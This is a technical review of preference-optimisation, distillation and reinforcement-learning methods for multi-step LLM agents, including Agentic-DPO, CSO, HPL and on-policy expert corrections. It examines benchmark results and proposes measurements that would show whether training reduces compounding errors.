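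$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\max(|a^+|,|a^-|)}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right]\right) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)$$

The square root keeps long actions from dominating short ones. The last term is an SFT loss, which Chen and Yuille call an anchor because it stops the expert's action from losing probability while the model learns to avoid the wrong one.

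They set $\beta$ to 0.008, far below the 0.1 to 0.5 that IPR uses, and $\lambda$ to 0.5. For an action of 25 tokens, the coefficient in front of the bracket is only 0.0016. Even if training widened the margin in the bracket by 20, the weight on further updates would fall only from 0.5 to 0.49, so the preference term acts as a small, almost constant push. Chen and Yuille calculate that this push is initially about a tenth as strong as the push from the SFT term.

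The method needed the anchor to outperform SFT. On StableToolBench, a model with two billion parameters scored 83.4% with SFT alone, using the same varied action formats, and 90.9% with the full method. With the preference term but no anchor, it scored 72.5%. Likelihood displacement would produce this pattern, but Chen and Yuille don't report the probabilities that would confirm it.

Agentic-DPO's weakest assumption is that any action different from the expert's is a mistake. A customer-service agent can often look up either the customer or the order first, and can word a reply in many ways. Agentic-DPO makes the alternatives the expert didn't choose less likely, even when they are equally good. This may do little harm when the expert's choice works, but the agent might need one of those alternatives when it fails.

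### Several renderings of one decision

The text of an action combines a decision with a format, and DPO can lower its loss by learning either. Chen and Yuille therefore show each decision in several forms. In one τ-bench example, the expert looks up a customer by name and postcode. The call appears in two formats, with either the tool's original name, `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, or a substitute, `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`. Both actions in a pair always appear in the same form, so format can't explain the preference.

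Another kind of rendering inserts a mistaken tool call, an error message and a remark that the previous call failed into the history before the decision. The expert action stays the same. In one example, the agent searches for a product using a customer's ID, gets no result, and then looks up the order as the expert did. This gives the agent some practice at continuing after a mistake, but the practice is artificial because the mistake doesn't come from the agent's own behaviour and leaves nothing to repair in the environment.

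Removing this second kind of rendering lowered the two-billion-parameter model's accuracy on altered StableToolBench tasks from 85.5% to 78.5%. The alterations include renamed tools, missing descriptions and irrelevant extra tools. None of them puts the agent in a situation where it has already made a mistake, so the result doesn't show whether the agent got better at recovering from mistakes.

### What Agentic-DPO achieved

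The table shows results for a nine-billion-parameter model, averaged over three random seeds. The figures after ± are standard deviations. DFT is a reweighted form of SFT that uses no wrong actions.

| Method | τ-bench retail | StableToolBench | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21.7 ± 2.2 | 78.5 | 45.6 |
| SFT with several renderings | 23.8 ± 4.2 | 92.2 | 52.4 |
| DFT | 33.0 ± 3.0 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
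| ETO | 20.9 ± 11.8 | 92.5 | 56.8 |
| Online GRPO | 40.0 ± 2.5 | 88.6 | Not tested |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4 ± 3.5 | 94.1 | 64.4 |

On τ-bench, Agentic-DPO nearly doubled the success rate of SFT and came within 1.4 points of online GRPO, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds. On StableToolBench, most of the improvement over SFT came from the renderings, which alone raised the score from 78.5% to 92.2%. The renderings made little difference on τ-bench.

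ETO's 20.9% with the largest model is weak evidence about training on whole trajectories in general. The spread was 11.8 points, so the three runs must have differed widely. ETO also clearly beat SFT with the smaller models, by 28.5% to 18.0% with two billion parameters and by 32.6% to 20.4% with four billion. The largest model's result is therefore better evidence of unstable training than of a method that can't work.

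DFT's 33.0% on τ-bench is a more serious challenge to the case for preference pairs, because DFT achieves more than half of Agentic-DPO's gain over SFT without comparing any actions. Chen and Yuille's ablations also don't include a run that continues training with the SFT term alone for as many updates as Agentic-DPO receives. Contrasting correct actions with wrong ones probably helps, since Agentic-DPO scores 41.4%, but its share of the gain is uncertain.

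Mind2Web shows most clearly what improved, because it scores single decisions in states that an expert reached, and Agentic-DPO trains in the same kind of state. The share of correct steps on Mind2Web rose from 45.6% to 64.4%.

Agentic-DPO's updates are also more than eight times as fast as GRPO's. They take longer than SFT updates, which Chen and Yuille attribute to processing two actions instead of one. The measured time therefore apparently excludes sampling wrong actions between updates. That sampling takes little compute compared with running whole conversations, because the model writes only one action at a time.

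The method depends heavily on its initial SFT stage. When Chen and Yuille skipped that stage, accuracy on StableToolBench fell to 0% for both models they tested, because the program could not parse any of the models' outputs. One model had scored 45.2% before any training, so it had lost the ability to write a valid tool call during preference training.

### Critical Step Optimization

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the agent's failures instead of the expert's successes. Its method, Critical Step Optimization (CSO), keeps a step from a failed run only if the agent succeeds after its action at that step is replaced. The agent is CK-Pro-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B already trained with SFT for web research.

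CSO collects failed runs on the training tasks. At every step of a failed run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates five alternative actions, then scores these and the agent's original action from 0 to 1 against a set of criteria. A step becomes a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65. CSO then restarts the run at that step with the alternative action, and the agent finishes the run. If the final answer is correct, the alternative and the original action form a preference pair for ordinary DPO.

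CSO has the agent finish the run after an alternative action, and keeps the action only if the agent reaches a correct answer. If Claude finished the run instead, the action might succeed only because Claude knew how to use it.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 103 text-only questions from GAIA and 100 questions from XBench-DeepSearch. When they applied DPO at every step, they used Claude's scores without checking any outcomes.

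| Method | GAIA | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.9% | 23% |
| ETO | 38.9% | 22% |
| DPO at every step | 38.9% | 25% |
| IPR | 44.6% | 24% |
| CSO | 49.5% | 29% |

Of the 103 GAIA questions, CSO correctly answered about 14 more than the SFT agent and five more than IPR. The lead over SFT is fairly convincing, but the lead over IPR could easily be chance, even though Li and colleagues ran each test three times. The CSO agent still scored well below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which supplied its better actions and scored 62.1% on GAIA.

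The ablation on verification is more informative than the comparison with other methods. Training on the 4,126 pairs selected by Claude's scores alone gave 43.6% on GAIA. Checking the outcomes left 671 pairs, or 16%, and raised the result to 49.5%. In most cases, then, an action that Claude rated much better did not turn a failed run into a successful one. Verifying alternatives without scoring them first gave 1,967 pairs and a result of 48.5%, one fewer correct answer, so the scores mainly save work.

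The source of the actions also mattered. Pairing Claude's successful actions with the agent's failed ones gave 49.5%, compared with 46.6% when both actions came from Claude and 42.7% when both came from the agent. The agent seems to improve more when the preferred actions are better than its own, and when the rejected actions are its own mistakes.

Li and colleagues say that the alternatives "demonstrably flip" the outcome, but their check has no control. An agent that chooses its actions partly at random might also succeed if it restarted from the same step with its original action. If it has a 20% chance of success from that step whatever it does next, and it tries five alternatives once each, at least one will succeed 67% of the time. Rerunning the original action several times would show how often the agent succeeds without changing it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward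 Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which likewise intervenes on steps of failed runs to find those that caused the failure, then trains on the corrected versions.

Verification also keeps more corrections of late mistakes than of early ones, because after the replacement the agent has to complete the rest of the task without another fatal error. With a step accuracy of 0.95, it would do so 77% of the time with five steps left, but only 13% of the time with 40 steps left. CSO would therefore discard most corrections of early mistakes in long tasks. Yet in the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the median error came only 18% of the way through. More of these corrections should pass as the agent improves, which is one reason to collect new failures after each round.

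In a test over several rounds on the easiest GAIA questions, CSO reached 61.5% in the second round and stayed there in the third. ETO rose at first but fell below the SFT agent by the third round, much as it had declined in Song and colleagues' experiments. Making CSO's pairs took about 168 million tokens per round, not counting the agent's own attempts. ETO took 212 million because it also samples complete expert trajectories.

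### Hierarchical Preference Learning

A single action can be too small a unit to compare. Suppose a household agent must put a cool mug in a cabinet, but after walking to the fridge it cools the mug only 10% of the time. Walking to the fridge then has an estimated value of about 0.1, and there is a 59% chance that five continuations from there would all fail, which would make the expert's first move look useless. Walking to the fridge and cooling the mug would look very good if they were evaluated together.

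Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), which Gao and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, adds pairs of such action groups to IPR's two kinds of pairs. It divides each expert trajectory into groups and, for each group, has the SFT agent produce an alternative of the same length from the same history. It estimates each group's value from five continuations that start where the group ends. The total loss is the sum of an SFT loss and DPO losses for whole trajectories, groups and IPR's step-level pairs.

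HPL starts training on short groups for which the expert's version is clearly better. It then adds somewhat longer groups and less obvious comparisons, and finally uses all the groups.

Gao and colleagues compared four ways of dividing a trajectory. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The average covers six scores because WebShop and the database environment InterCode-SQL each have both an average reward and a success rate.

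| Method | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | WebShop success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.6 | 73.6 | 31.8 | 60.9 |
| ETO | 72.6 | 77.9 | 33.2 | 63.5 |
| IPR | 73.1 | 78.1 | 33.7 | 63.8 |
| HPL, three equal groups | 78.3 | 78.9 | 34.3 | 65.2 |
| HPL, three steps per group | 85.7 | 78.6 | 33.8 | 66.3 |
| HPL, split where the agent is uncertain | 83.1 | 83.3 | 35.3 | 66.9 |
| HPL, split by GPT-4o | 82.6 | 84.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 |

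Most of HPL's advantage comes from ALFWorld, where tasks divide naturally into finding an object, changing it and putting it somewhere. On WebShop, HPL's best version completed about three more of the 200 tasks than IPR. Having GPT-4o divide the actions into meaningful groups helped only slightly more than splitting them wherever the agent's choice of action was most uncertain, which needs no outside model.

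The order of training accounted for much of the gain. In a separate ablation, the average was 67.8 with the full schedule and 65.3 when the model trained on all groups from the start. Gao and colleagues also removed each of the three DPO losses in turn, and removing the group loss lowered scores the most. Groups also required fewer model calls than single steps, with roughly 194,000 to 221,000 on ALFWorld compared with 750,000 for IPR.

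The theory behind HPL is less persuasive than its results. Gao and colleagues prove that groups of a suitable length reduce the variance of the loss while adding little bias, but the suitable length depends on how steeply the task discounts later rewards. With their setting of $\beta = 0.3$, a maximum reward of 1 and a permitted bias of 0.1, the formula requires groups of 637 steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and 39 steps at 0.9. No attempt in their experiments could exceed 30 steps, and their environments give the whole reward at the end, which corresponds to a discount factor close to 1.

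Step-level losses may help for reasons other than better credit assignment. Truong and colleagues trained a research agent with DPO on whole trajectories, then added pairs of similar steps from a better and a worse attempt. The agent's score rose from 21.3% to 36.2% on GAIA and from 61.6% to 76.0% on Bamboogle, another set of search questions. The step from the better attempt always counted as preferred, so these pairs added no information about which steps had mattered. Truong and colleagues attribute the gain to finer supervision, but it could also come from giving each pair of steps its own term in the loss. A large change in one part of a long trajectory would then no longer shrink the updates everywhere else.

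### The states each method trains in

Credit assignment identifies a better action in a given state, but whether that reduces compounding errors also depends on which states the training data cover.

| Method | History before the choice | Preferred text | Rejected text | Evidence for the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | Correct steps of a solution | A correct next step | The first wrong step | Judgment by people or GPT-4 |
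| Self-Explore | Steps before the first fatal one | A correct completion | The first fatal step | Four failed completions |
| IPR | The expert's | The rest of the expert trajectory | The rest of the agent's attempt | Five continuations and the final reward |
| Agentic-DPO | The expert's, sometimes with an invented mistake | The expert's action | The agent's likeliest different action | None beyond the expert's choice |
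| CSO | The agent's own, from a failed run | Claude's action | The agent's action | A successful run by the agent |
| HPL's groups | The expert's | The expert's group of actions | The agent's group of actions | Five continuations |

Agentic-DPO mainly lowers the agent's error rate in the expert's states. This reduces $\varepsilon$ in the quadratic bound for cloning, $T^2\varepsilon$, but does not change the factor $T^2$. The agent leaves the expert's path less often, but it has not been trained on the histories that its own mistakes produce. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their method can't discover the new states that the agent's own behaviour leads to, and they recommend it for tasks in which expert trajectories cover the important decisions.

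This limit didn't prevent a large gain on τ-bench. Under the formula $p^n$, the success rate rises from 21.7% to 41.4% if the risk of a fatal mistake at each step falls by only about two fifths, whatever the length of the task. An agent can achieve that by choosing better actions in ordinary situations, without learning to recover from mistakes. It may also apply what it learns in the expert's states to similar histories.

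In IPR and HPL, the rejected text can continue for several steps after the agent has departed from the expert, so training covers some of the states that follow a mistake. But as with ETO, training only makes the agent's actions in those states less likely and doesn't show a better way to continue.

CSO is the closest of these methods to DAgger, in which an expert says what to do in the states the learner reaches. A failed run may contain several mistakes before the step CSO selects. If the replacement action leads to success, training on the pair teaches the agent to recover from a history it produced itself. This addresses covariate shift directly, at least for failures that one better action can repair. Li and colleagues don't report how many of their 671 pairs have an earlier mistake in the history, so it isn't clear how much of CSO's gain comes from learning to recover and how much from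 avoiding a first mistake.

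## Whether higher scores mean fewer accumulated errors

A success rate doesn't show why an agent succeeds. Under the formula $p^n$, an agent with a step accuracy of 95% finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time if every mistake is fatal. Any one of these changes would raise that to 49%:

| Change | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Step accuracy rises to 96.5% | $0.965^{20} = 0.49$ |
| The agent repairs 30% of its mistakes | $(1 - 0.7 \times 0.05)^{20} = 0.49$ |
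| The agent finishes in 14 steps | $0.95^{14} = 0.49$ |

The second calculation ignores the extra steps that repairs take. Fewer fatal errors accumulate in all three cases, but only the agent that repairs its mistakes has become better at dealing with them.

A score may also rise without any reduction in accumulated errors. Suppose an agent has a step accuracy of 96.5% but makes one particular wrong decision, such as buying a product without selecting the required option, in 27% of tasks regardless of their length. This agent also finishes 36% of 20-step tasks, and correcting that one mistake raises the rate to 49%.

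A successful attempt can still contain errors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) analyses 2,790 labelled attempts by web research agents. At least one error appeared in 36.9% of the successful attempts and 97.3% of the failed ones.

A compounding explanation is easy to fit to final scores. *Less Is More* (2026) compares ways of using language models to analyse program code. With the same 72-billion-parameter model, a tool-using agent got 25.0% of results right and another approach got 58.3%. The agent took 4.8 steps on average. The paper calculates that a step accuracy of 90% would give a success rate of roughly 59%, and considers this consistent with the gap. But for step errors alone to explain the 25.0%, step accuracy would have to be about 75%. The paper also describes agents that kept calling tools to gather context without ever addressing the question, and it says that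 the compounding hypothesis was not "experimentally isolated".

### Four measurements that would separate the explanations

**Success by task length.** Researchers would test both agents on tasks of several lengths whose steps are equally hard. On 40-step tasks, the original agent would succeed 13% of the time. More accurate steps, repairs, or a route 30% shorter at every length would each raise this to 24%. The agent with the single bad habit would go from 18% to 24%. Its success rate would improve by the same factor at every length, whereas in the other cases the factor would grow with length. This test can therefore show whether a gain is related to accumulation, but it can't distinguish between more accurate steps, repairs and shorter routes.

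To compare step accuracy, researchers would give both agents identical histories and score only the next action. Some histories should be correct and others should contain mistakes, because training may improve an agent in only one of these cases. Detecting a rise in step accuracy from 95% to 96.5% takes about 2,800 independent decisions per agent, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detection.

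Matching is necessary because an agent's attempts determine which states it reaches. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label the steps five models took on the same tasks. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. On hard tasks it tended to stop early, before it could make many more mistakes.

A large improvement in matched states may lead to only a small improvement in complete attempts. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) gave an untrained model with eight billion parameters a more compact description of its situation. In an assisted test on 16-step tasks, the model's agreement with the reference solution in the later stages rose from 38.8% to 77.5%. When it worked alone, its completion rate rose from one task in 20 to three in 20.

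**Completion after an inserted error.** Researchers would put the same mistake into both agents' attempts at the same point, then measure how often each agent finishes. In the example, agents that can't repair mistakes would never finish. With ten steps left, the agent that repairs 30% of its mistakes would finish 21% of the time, compared with 70% without the inserted mistake. Researchers would also need to run each agent from the same point without the mistake, because an agent whose ordinary steps are more accurate will finish more often after a successful repair, even if it is no better at repairing mistakes.

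An agent's rate of recovery from its own naturally occurring mistakes is a poor measure of how well it repairs them. According to figures cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the edits of a coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The paper notes that task difficulty may explain part of such a difference. Comparing agents before and after training is harder still. An agent that has learned to avoid easy mistakes is left with the hard ones, so its recovery rate can fall even if it has become better at repairs. It may also make its first mistake later, leaving fewer steps to fix it.

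*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* deals with both problems by inserting the same rejected tool call after the same four correct actions and giving each agent the same number of remaining steps. Its attempts without the inserted call follow the model's own states, though, so they don't show how much harm the call did. The experiment also covers only one type of error and one family of tasks.

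**Number of steps.** If an agent has found a shorter route, its successful attempts at the same tasks will take fewer steps, for example 14 instead of 20. Only successful attempts should be counted, because an agent that gives up early also takes fewer steps. Making fewer mistakes can also reduce the number of steps, since a wrong action often takes several more to undo. Researchers would therefore have to compare attempts without mistakes to show that the agent found a shorter route.

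In the idealised example, each explanation predicts a different combination of results:

| Explanation | Success from 20 to 40 steps | Accuracy after a correct history | Completion after an inserted error | Steps in flawless attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate steps | Relative gain grows | Rises from 95% to 96.5% | Stays at zero | Unchanged |
| Better repairs | Relative gain grows | Unchanged | Rises to 30% of the undisturbed rate | Unchanged |
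| Shorter route | Relative gain grows if the saving is proportional | Unchanged | Stays at zero | Falls from 20 to 14 |
| One corrected habit | Relative gain stays the same | Rises only at that decision | Stays at zero | Unchanged, or one more |

Real training will probably produce a mixture, so a study would need several of these measurements.

Testing agents with inserted errors is practical even in complicated environments. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) has computer-use agents take over work that already contains an error, and scores these attempts separately from those that start clean. Fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model on 8,577 verified recoveries raised one of the paper's recovery measures from 19.9% to 35.2%, while fine-tuning on successful trajectories from the same workflows raised it only to 23.6%. From a clean start, the share of tasks solved in at least one of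 three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5% with recoveries and to 13.8% with successful trajectories. Because both training sets came from the same workflows, the comparison is fairly good evidence that training on recoveries caused much of the gain. However, the training was ordinary SFT, not preference optimisation.

### What preference-training studies have measured

Shi and colleagues ask whether DMPO can cope with noisy training data and "mitigate compounding errors". Their only evidence that it reduces these errors is the average reward on the test tasks, which is consistent with every explanation in the table.

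Their length experiment varies the length of the rejected trajectories used in training, not the length of the test tasks, so it doesn't fill the gap. An agent trained on short rejected trajectories could still fail long tasks without the experiment revealing it.

Li and colleagues come closer to measuring success by length, because they report CSO's results for each of GAIA's three difficulty levels. Harder questions generally take more steps. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

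| GAIA level | Questions | SFT | ETO | IPR | CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| 2 | 52 | 18 | 19 | 22 | 25 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

CSO multiplied the SFT agent's success rate by 1.33 at level 1, 1.39 at level 2 and 2 at level 3. A lower risk of error per step would make this factor grow with task length, but the jump at level 3 comes from a single question, and a constant factor of about 1.35 would fit the results just as well. The levels also require different kinds of reasoning, so even a clear trend wouldn't isolate the effect of length.

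Gao and colleagues break down HPL's results on ALFWorld by type of chore. Their smaller model learned to pick up and place one object relatively early in training, and improved most in the later phases on harder chores, such as cleaning an object or moving two. This shows the order in which the agent learned its skills, but it is weak evidence about whether fewer errors accumulated. Cleaning an object is a different kind of task from picking one up, as well as a longer one, and the later phases also added new training pairs.

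Agentic-DPO's large gain over SFT on Mind2Web is the best comparison on matched states, because every model chooses its next action on the same recorded pages. Part of what the method does must therefore be to improve decisions in ordinary states, but the recordings don't include states that the agent's own mistakes would produce.

There is a little evidence on how many steps agents take. On ScienceWorld, plots of the score after each action show ETO's agent reaching higher scores in fewer actions than the SFT agent. In two of the plotted tasks, it reached the full score before the expert did. But these are individual cases, and an agent that wasted fewer actions on mistakes would produce the same plots as one that had found shorter solutions. Turn limits make the number of steps matter more. Gao and colleagues stop attempts after 30 turns on ALFWorld and 10 on WebShop, so an agent that merely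 stops repeating itself can finish tasks on which it would otherwise have run out of turns.

None of these studies inserts the same error into an agent's attempts before and after preference training. Chen and Yuille put invented mistakes into the training histories but didn't test whether the agent recovered from them. Li and Cai did count recoveries before and after training, but they used online reinforcement learning, and the mistakes arose naturally.

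### Stability in a gridworld and a racing task

Preference training can also change scores by damaging the policy. *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a study for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on multi-turn interactions, examines when this happens by comparing DPO, Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), GRPO, and GRPO with an added behaviour-cloning term. CPO is related to DPO but uses no reference policy and adds an SFT loss on the preferred text. The two test domains are a gridworld written as tokens and a racing task in which the model shares control of the car and has to plan many steps ahead.

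The study reports that DPO and CPO may degrade the policy when the rejected examples aren't actually worse than the preferred ones. Agentic-DPO faces this risk because it treats any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. DPO and CPO also had trouble recovering the variety of the pretrained model's behaviour. For example, a driver might pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and a policy that has lost one of these options could get stuck when the other is blocked. Adding behaviour cloning to GRPO made it more robust in some but not all of the multi-turn settings.

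*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) found a similar contrast in a single-turn task, adjusting audio in response to written requests. With a small $\beta$, DPO could leave the model unable to produce the required format, while GRPO kept the format correct in every case, even with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The paper explains that offline DPO supervises only the two responses in each pair, so the probabilities of all other responses change unchecked. GRPO scores the model's current outputs and can penalise a malformed one as soon as it appears.

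If GRPO outperforms DPO on long tasks, this may be because DPO damaged the model's basic abilities, rather than because online training gave the agent practice with its own mistakes. Measuring accuracy after correct histories would also help distinguish these explanations, since a damaged policy should do badly even there.

### How well models judge single steps

Most of these measurements require judging which steps are wrong, and researchers increasingly use language models for this. To test how well this works, Fan and colleagues had five models each attempt 200 tasks from four benchmarks, covering question answering, web research, tool use and customer service. Pairs of human experts labelled all 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, agreeing on 89.1% before discussing the rest. The experts could see labels suggested by three models, which may have influenced them, but a separate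 group that labelled 100 attempts without suggestions agreed with the final labels on 84% of steps.

Fan and colleagues then had 20 models label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning enabled, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but identified the first error in 65.8% of attempts. (An attempt without errors counted as correct if the model found none.) The models tended to label too many steps correct and had particular trouble with neutral ones, such as a reasonable search that turned up nothing.

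On the longest quarter of attempts in each benchmark, the judges' step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, depending on the model, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that an early mistake sets off later ones, which hide the original cause. A first error that comes late may also be harder to find because the judge has to be right about more steps. If the first error is at step 10, the judge has to accept nine correct steps and then catch the tenth. A judge that is right about each step 90% of the time, independently, would manage this in 35% of cases, compared with 73% for an error at step 3.

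In the human labelling, a step counts as incorrect if it depends on an earlier mistake, until the agent corrects that mistake or moves on to something unrelated. A count of incorrect steps therefore can't distinguish one lasting mistake from many separate ones. In failed GAIA attempts, 62.6% of steps were incorrect, compared with 12.4% in successful ones. Fan and colleagues conclude from such differences that failures come from an accumulation of local mistakes, not from a single wrong action, but one uncorrected mistake a little over a third of the way through an attempt would also produce the 62.6%.

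A judge that errs on nearly a fifth of steps is a serious limitation when comparing an agent before and after training, because the change to detect may be only 1.5 points. The errors would cancel only if the judge treated both agents' steps alike, which it may not do because training can change an agent's style as well as its decisions. Judge errors also affect training data. If the judge misses the first mistake and marks a later one, the preference pair teaches the agent to act differently at a step where it may be too late to recover. CSO's check on final outcomes removes many such pairs, but a method that relies only on the judge's scores keeps them.

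Fan and colleagues improved a judge by training it on 800 of the labelled attempts, which raised its step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, which Li and Cai used to count recoveries, may also do better than the 20 tested. Researchers don't need a judge in environments where a program can check every action, as in the running-sum experiment.

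## Training in the states an agent reaches by itself

If agents fail because they never learned what to do after their own mistakes, then training them in the states they reach by themselves should work better than training them on a fixed set of data. A clean test would change only the states and keep the teacher, the amount of data and the loss the same, but most studies change several of these at once.

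### Expert corrections partway through a run

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues come fairly close to a clean test in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. A student model starts fixing a software bug. At a turn picked at random from the first 30, an expert model takes over and finishes the job. The expert sees the student's whole history, with no sign that another model wrote it. The student then trains on the expert's part of the run if the final patch passes the project's tests. The data are "on-policy" in that the student produced the states.

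In one of these runs, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns. The expert then found it, and wrote and tested a patch that solved the problem. Training on this run gives the student an example of how to continue from the middle of a failing attempt. ETO's preference pairs contain no such examples.

DAgger also has an expert label the student's states, but it asks for a single action at each one. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer) gives two reasons why this is awkward for language models: tests can check a finished patch but not a single action, and the expert has to process the history again at every turn. If the student hands over to the expert only once, the expert processes that history only once.

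The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model already trained on 2,000 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the expert. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Further training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert trajectories | 40.0% |

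Training on corrections worked better than ordinary imitation and used fewer trajectories. The best mixture solved 20 more issues than training on 3,000 expert trajectories did. Part of that lead could be chance, but the smaller student, with seven billion parameters, also gained more from corrections than from imitation.

Whether the student learned to recover is less clear. GPT-5 sorted the failed attempts by cause. Among those that ended without a patch, the agent was stuck in a loop in 53.7% of cases after training with the best mixture and 50.0% after ordinary imitation. Scores also rose only slightly with later handovers, which should give the expert more mistakes to repair. With equal amounts of data, they were 31.0% for handovers in turns 0–6, 32.4% for turns 7–15 and 32.6% for turns 16–30, a range of eight issues.

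Training on states the student reached by itself was not enough without better actions to imitate. Training the larger student on its own complete runs severely lowered its score, even though every run had passed the tests. When training used the student's part of the corrected runs as well as the expert's, the score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, almost back to its level before training. A run can pass the tests despite many bad actions, such as reading the same files repeatedly. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed runs that repeated the same action three times in a row or issued 20 consecutive file-reading commands. This filter discarded under 4% of the larger student's runs, but without it that student scored 36.4% and the smaller student did worse than before training.

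### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student acts throughout the run and a teacher model evaluates what it writes. At each state the student visits, the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token of the student's response. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

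where $\tau$ is a trajectory that the student $\pi_\theta$ produces. If the student gives "buy now" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the log-ratio is 2.3, and training pushes the student's probability down. The student gets this feedback on every token, whereas a task reward typically comes once per run. But the method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which most commercial interfaces don't provide.

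*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* compares distillation with two methods in which the teacher also acts. In one, the student starts and the teacher finishes. In the other, the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act at each turn, and the teacher is chosen less often as training goes on. In both, the teacher writes out the action it would take at every state, and the student learns to imitate those actions. The students are Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, and the teacher is a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The scores cover 466 of the SWE-bench Verified issues.

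| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Random mixture of turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With the smaller student, distillation resolved about two more issues than SFT, so training on the student's own states alone hardly helped. The random mixture resolved about 20 more. According to the paper, a weak student's early runs go wrong so soon that the teacher ends up giving feedback on hopeless situations, while the teacher's own turns keep a mixed run on course. The GRPO row is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because GRPO trained on 293 tasks and the other methods drew on 2,338.

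The paper also measured the divergence between student and teacher in states the smaller student reached by itself. With SFT, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the two mixed methods, it stayed near 0.10. Covariate shift would produce the kind of rise seen with SFT.

Low divergence between teacher and student can also be a bad sign. *State-OPD* (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter teacher take over household tasks in ALFWorld from points that students had reached. The teacher read either the student's full history or only its actions and observations, without its reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning of a four-billion-parameter student raised the teacher's success rate by 0.8 percentage points at early handovers and 20.3 points at late ones. A teacher that read the reasoning also diverged less from the student at later turns, where its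 guidance was weakest. The student's wrong ideas had apparently influenced the teacher, much as wrong solutions in the context misled the models in *Contextual Drag*.

State-OPD hides the student model's earlier reasoning from the teacher and samples extra responses where the student is uncertain. For a 4-billion-parameter student, it raised the average success rate across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop from 26.1% with ordinary distillation to 31.7%, close to the teacher's 33.3%. Most of that gain came from ALFWorld. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the average rose only from 18.9% to 20.8%. Each result comes from a single training run.

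Imitating the teacher more closely also may not help if the student can't follow up on the teacher's action. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) therefore strengthens the teacher's influence at turns where its action improves the student's final result.

### Online reinforcement learning with GRPO

GRPO learns from rewards and needs no teacher. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and each run's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

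$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If two of eight runs succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO makes every token the agent wrote in the successful runs more likely and every token it wrote in the failed runs less likely. It limits how much a token's probability can usefully change in one update. PPO trains a second network to estimate how well the agent should do, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. According to *RC-GRPO* (2026), this saves about half the memory.

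GRPO gives every action in a run the same advantage, so it has the same difficulty with credit assignment as DPO on whole trajectories. It improves on a fixed data set because each new batch of runs comes from the current agent. When the agent stops making one mistake, the next batch contains the mistakes it still makes.

This works only if the runs in a group differ in reward. If they all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, a problem that *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) addresses. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and fails the task if it makes any mistake, finishes 36% of 20-step tasks, and 97% of groups of eight runs contain both successes and failures. On 100-step tasks, it succeeds 0.6% of the time, and only about 5% of groups contain both. An agent trained with GRPO therefore learns least from long tasks, where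 errors accumulate most, unless the task gives partial rewards or the agent starts out fairly competent.

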